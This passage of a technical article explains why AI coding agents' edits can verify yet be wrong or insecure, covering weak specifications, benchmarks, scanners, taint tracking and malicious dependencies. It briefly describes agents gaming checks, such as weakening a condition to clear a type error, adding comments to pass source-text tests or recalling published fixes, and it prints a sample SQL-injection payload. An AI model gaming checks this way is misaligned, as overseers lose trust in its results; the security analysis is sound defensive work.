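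Specifications are also long. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines, while the developers' fixes change 14 lines on average.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program satisfies its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the program can be wrong too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny. A function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 satisfies that specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the answer should be 7. Similarly, a specification for `load_invoice` that required only a positive whole number would accept `row[0]`.

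Sometimes there is hardly any specification. In a reproduction of an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, because the system's prompt had no instruction to include one. Dafny therefore checked those programs only for things like whether they always finish. Calling 99.1% of the programs "verified" would be accurate but would give readers almost no information about whether they were correct.

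One research system accepted only programs that satisfied a named specification. Even so, 11.5% of the accepted programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, but faulty tests could also explain some failures.

For larger changes, the most common fault is that the specification leaves out part of the task. Ma and colleagues had models audit the specifications that Opus wrote from the bug reports, and only 56% passed. In 42.5% of cases, the specification didn't cover all the behaviour the bug report required. A proof about `load_invoice` doesn't help if the fix also needed a change in `views.py` that the specification omits. An axiom can also be wrong. If it stated that the database returns the total first, the verifier would accept `row[0]` and reject the correct program.

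A harness can catch some of these faults by testing the specification itself. Ma and colleagues required that the unrepaired program fail verification. They also made small changes to the correct program, one at a time, and checked that most of the altered versions failed. For example, a specification is too weak if it still accepts the function after `row[1]` is changed to `row[0]`.

No such check can establish that a specification matches what the user meant. If the specification for the administrator change contains the same misreading of "administrators" as the code, the proof still succeeds. Somebody has to ask the user about a concrete case, such as whether the administrator of one customer's account may open another customer's invoices.

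## Why a well-formed edit can still be insecure

People who request a feature usually describe what should work, and rarely what unauthorized users must not be able to do. Tests based on the same description have the same gap. Each of the next two edits to `load_invoice` still shows customers the totals of their own invoices, but also lets them see other people's.

### Two insecure versions of the invoice function

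The first edit changes one word:

```diff
-    if row is None or row[0] != user.id:
+    if row is None and row[0] != user.id:
```

If the invoice exists, `row is None` is false, so the whole condition is false and the function doesn't block access. Any logged-in user can therefore read it. If the invoice doesn't exist, Python evaluates `row[0]` and raises an error. The syntax tree has the same shape as before, with `and` in place of `or` at the top.

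The second edit puts the invoice number directly into the text of the query:

```diff
     row = db.execute(
-        "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
-        (invoice_id,),
+        f"SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = {invoice_id}"
     ).fetchone()
```

This also parses, and for an ordinary number such as 1 it gives the same result as before. But `views.py` takes the number from the web address, where a visitor can type anything. Suppose Bob is customer 8 and submits `0 UNION SELECT 8, total FROM invoices WHERE id = 1`. The database then receives this command:

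```sql
SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = 0
UNION SELECT 8, total FROM invoices WHERE id = 1
```

There is no invoice 0, so the only row comes from the second line. It contains Alice's total, with 8 where the owner's customer number should be. The ownership check is intact, but it lets Bob through because 8 is his customer number. This attack is called SQL injection, and Bob could use it to read other tables too.

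| Check | `and` in the ownership check | Query built from a string |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Misses it | Misses it |
| Type checker | Reports it if annotations say that `row` can be `None` | Reports it if `execute` accepts only safe queries |
| Test in which Alice loads her own invoice | Misses it | Misses it |
| Test in which Bob asks for Alice's invoice by number | Fails, as it should | Misses it |
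| Test in which Bob submits a piece of SQL | Fails, but only because a missing invoice now causes a crash | Fails, as it should |
| Security scanner | Misses it | Usually reports it |

The type checker would flag the first edit for the crash. An agent could clear that error by shortening the condition to `if row is None:`, which type-checks but still lets any user see all users' invoices.

### Benchmarks that test function and security together

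Measuring how often agents write such code requires tasks where a solution can work and still be open to attack. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 small server applications, each to be written in 14 web frameworks. The model receives a description of what the application should do. Functional tests check whether the result works, and then attacks written by security experts run against the live program. Some attacks use only its public interface, while others search its database for things like unencrypted passwords.

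In February 2025, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The security scores are upper bounds because a program can be insecure even if the attacks tried against it fail.

The tasks in BaxBench start from scratch, whereas an agent usually edits an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. To make each request, the researchers found a commit that had fixed a vulnerability and went back to the version before it. They then removed the whole feature that contained the vulnerability and had a model describe that feature without mentioning security. The agent writes the feature from this description, and hidden tests check whether it works and is secure. A task is valid only if the old vulnerable version passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while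 the fixed version passes both.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other agent tested, but its solutions were both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks. So 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2026 on 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent fills in missing functions, writes whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The team's experts rewrote the security tests they had inherited so that the tests attack the running program. Many of the old tests only searched the source text, and an agent could pass some by adding the right comment.

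Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks. The table shows four other models, which the researchers also ran with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The last two columns are calculated from their pass rates.

| Model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Insecure share of working solutions (%) | Insecure share with the reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
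| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 72 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 75 | 59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 76 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 76 | 73 |

A security reminder takes almost no effort to add, and it helped three of the four models a lot. On SusVibes, where the standard prompt already contained a general reminder, naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude 4 Sonnet's share of solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

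Endor Labs, which sells security software, reported similar results in 2026 in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on SusVibes. In April, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on function and 24.0% on security, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* says that Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken the lead on both measures.

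### What these rates mean for ordinary edits

Every task in SusVibes is a feature that a human programmer once implemented insecurely, and Wu and colleagues deliberately picked difficult vulnerabilities, so these percentages don't apply to everyday edits. The original human versions would score 0% on security, so the results don't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

Rates of insecure code are much lower on other sets of tasks. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an agent wrote the 28 BaxBench applications in the FastAPI framework. Of the 23 that worked, 16 withstood the attacks, so 30% were insecure. When the agent could look up security requirements, 20 of 22 working applications withstood them. With another framework, Flask, 18 of 24 working applications were secure without this help and 15 of 18 with it, so the secure share rose but fewer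 applications worked. On *SecRepoBench*, where agents complete half-written features, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3 model wrote working code in 76.4% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 53.5%.

The problem predates coding agents. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the completions in security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. Veracode, a security vendor, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that the average security pass rate of more than 100 models over four years was 56%, with no improvement over time.

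A model's memory of public code can make its scores too low or too high. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability. A model may also remember the later fix. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, Not Reasoning* that some early scores on Endor Labs' leaderboard were too high because agents had recalled the published fixes or found traces of them in their working directory.

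Agents that rebuilt a larger part of a project produced code that was both working and secure at least as often as agents that filled in single functions, even though less of their code worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code surrounding a missing function leads an agent to repeat the old insecure design. If so, an agent editing a file full of queries built by concatenating strings may well add another one.

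### Rules that ban dangerous patterns

Some insecure code has a recognisable form, and a scanner can look for it without running the program. The scanner Semgrep uses rules much like the rewrite rules described earlier, except that they only report a match. This one bans formatted strings in database calls:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: string-built-query
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Pass values to the database as parameters.
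    pattern: $DB.execute(f"...{$VALUE}...")
```

It would report the second edit to `load_invoice`. It would also report a harmless query that inserts a fixed table name from the program itself. And it would miss this version, which joins two pieces of text before the call instead of using a formatted string:

```python
    query = "SELECT owner, total FROM invoices WHERE id = " + invoice_id
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
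```

Taint tracking follows the value instead of matching the form. For the insecure query, an analyser such as CodeQL would work roughly like this:

1. It marks `request.args["id"]` in `views.py` as tainted, because a visitor controls it. Such a place is called a source.
2. It follows the value into the call of `load_invoice`, where it becomes `invoice_id`.
3. It marks the query as tainted too, because the program builds it from `invoice_id`.
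4. It sees the tainted text arrive as the first argument of `db.execute`, which is on its list of dangerous places, called sinks, and raises an alert.

The original version passes the number as the second argument, which the database treats as a value, so the analyser raises no alert. It should also raise none if the program first converts the text with `int()`, because a whole number can't contain a command. If the analyser doesn't account for this, it raises a false alarm. If the project calls the database through its own function, and the analyser can't follow that function and doesn't have it on its list, it misses the attack.

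### Interfaces that accept only safe queries

A project can also make the insecure query a type error. Python has a type, `LiteralString`, for text that comes entirely from the program's own source code. The project can give its database class this method:

```python
class Database:
    def execute(self, sql: LiteralString, params: tuple = ()):
        ...
```

The original query passes because it is written out in `invoices.py`. The formatted string contains `invoice_id`, so a type checker that supports `LiteralString` rejects the call if the function declares that argument as a `str`. It doesn't matter which file the value came from or how many variables it passed through.

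The checker also rejects some harmless code, such as a query with a whole number inserted into it. An agent can switch the check off for one line with a comment, so the harness needs a rule against such comments.

Types can help with access control too. Suppose only one function, `authorise(user, invoice)`, may create a value of type `OwnedInvoice`, and every function that displays an invoice accepts only that type. If an agent adds a page that tries to display an invoice without calling `authorise`, the code doesn't type-check. But if `authorise` contains `and` where it should contain `or`, the code still type-checks. The types guarantee that the program calls `authorise`, and one function is easier to review than every page, but somebody still has to verify that `authorise` is correct.

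### How often scanners are wrong

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 39% of a set of model-written samples vulnerable and 61% secure. Semgrep's results matched their judgments on 65% of the samples, and CodeQL's on 61%. Labeling every sample secure would also have matched on 61%. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanners, because people checked each sample for one weakness and a scanner may have found a different, real one.

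In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for weaknesses that scanners miss. They ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on 1,355 Python samples, and 654 produced no alert. A language model then searched those 654 for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in an isolated environment. It succeeded at least partly in 95 of them, about one in seven. The weaknesses that neither scanner reported included predictable random numbers and password hashes that are too easy to crack.

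The samples came from collections of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate in an ordinary project is probably lower. However, the researchers tried to exploit only what the model had already suspected, so the 654 may include more misses.

Static analyzers can miss weaknesses far more often when the weaknesses have no typical form. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark.

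### Sending alerts back to the model

Lunghi and colleagues also tested whether alerts help a model while it writes. In their Steering method, the harness runs Semgrep after each completed line if the code so far parses. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness deletes the reported line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the user's message, and lets the model continue from there. If the same alert comes back, the model starts again from the beginning. Unlike Trellis, Steering doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

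The best result came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a benchmark built from tasks where scanners tend to raise alerts. Steering increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. But a control in which the model criticised and revised its own code without a scanner reached 63.5%. The advantage of the alerts was mostly that they required fewer output tokens, since Steering used 1.7 times as many as plain generation and self-criticism used 18.3 times as many.

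No method improved results on all three benchmarks. Alerts helped most when the repair was local, such as replacing one XML parser with a safer one. They would probably also help with the string-built query, since the repair changes only the call.

Models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. The BaxBench applications have to accept connections from outside their container, or the tests can't reach them. Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this, and after an alert the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. The program then usually failed its functional tests. Every attack also failed, because the attacker couldn't reach the program either, so security scores should count only working programs.

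A team that measures success by the number of alerts will overestimate the benefit of scanner feedback. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, this feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts. Only two of the 12 showed a significant gain when a separate judge, validated against human labels, assessed security.

### Missing checks and errors of intent

The `and` edit contains nothing that a general rule could ban. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that scanners are good at finding dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. Taint tracking doesn't help, because the function is meant to send an invoice's total from the database to a visitor, and whether a particular visitor may see it depends on a policy. The team could write a rule that every function reading the `invoices` table must compare `row[0]` with `user.id`, but the faulty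 version still contains that comparison, even though Python never reaches it when the invoice exists.

The results by type of weakness fit this explanation. Across the six models Wu and colleagues tested, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can usually prevent with a local check. The figure was 23.9% for injection and 18.3% for access control. It was only 0.7% when the program had to withhold certain information, and the reminder to write secure code hardly helped there. An agent can't tell from the code alone which data a customer considers private.

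Some requirements concern how a program runs, such as how long it takes, rather than the answers it returns. In one SusVibes task, an agent wrote a password-checking function for Django. It always returned the correct answer, but for certain accounts it skipped the slow calculation that Django normally performs and returned immediately. An attacker can measure the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

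Asking a model to look for such gaps helps only sometimes. In *SecProbe* (2026), agents had to find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and the best one, GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in 28.3% of its runs. A different model may find what the first one missed. In Wu and colleagues' study, 44.0% of the tasks had a secure solution from at least one of the six models, compared with 25.1% from the best single model. But a user with six working versions still has to find out which one is secure.

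For access control, it is more dependable to write down the policy and test it. A harness could log in as Bob, submit one of Alice's invoice numbers to every page that takes one, and check that each request is refused. This would catch the `and` edit and any new page that lacks the check. A person has to list the exceptions, such as administrators, and a reviewer should approve changes to that list.

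### Dependencies that an edit adds

Suppose a user wants invoices as PDF files, and the agent adds a line to `requirements.txt`, the list of packages the application needs, and an import to `views.py`:

```diff
+from invoicepdf import render
```

A model can invent the name of a package and import it. If no such package exists, the import fails and somebody notices. But an attacker who guesses which names models tend to invent can publish a package under one of them. A type checker may then report that the module is missing, and the obvious repair is to install it, which installs the attacker's package. Installing a Python package can run its code, so the damage may happen before the application starts.

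The edit adds two lines to the project, but the package may add thousands to the program and require further packages. A scan of the project's own files normally doesn't cover the code in these packages. Once imported, the package's code generally has the same access to the database as `load_invoice`, and it doesn't have to call the ownership check.

A harness should therefore treat a new dependency as a separate decision. It can stop whenever `requirements.txt` changes and have a person confirm that the package exists, is the intended one, and is needed by the project. It can accept only packages from an approved list. It can also record the hash of each package file to ensure that every later installation uses the same file, although this does not ensure that the file is harmless.

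Tools such as pip-audit compare a project's packages with databases of published vulnerabilities, so they can't detect a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. A package that passes today can have a known vulnerability next month, so developers have to repeat the check even when the code hasn't changed.
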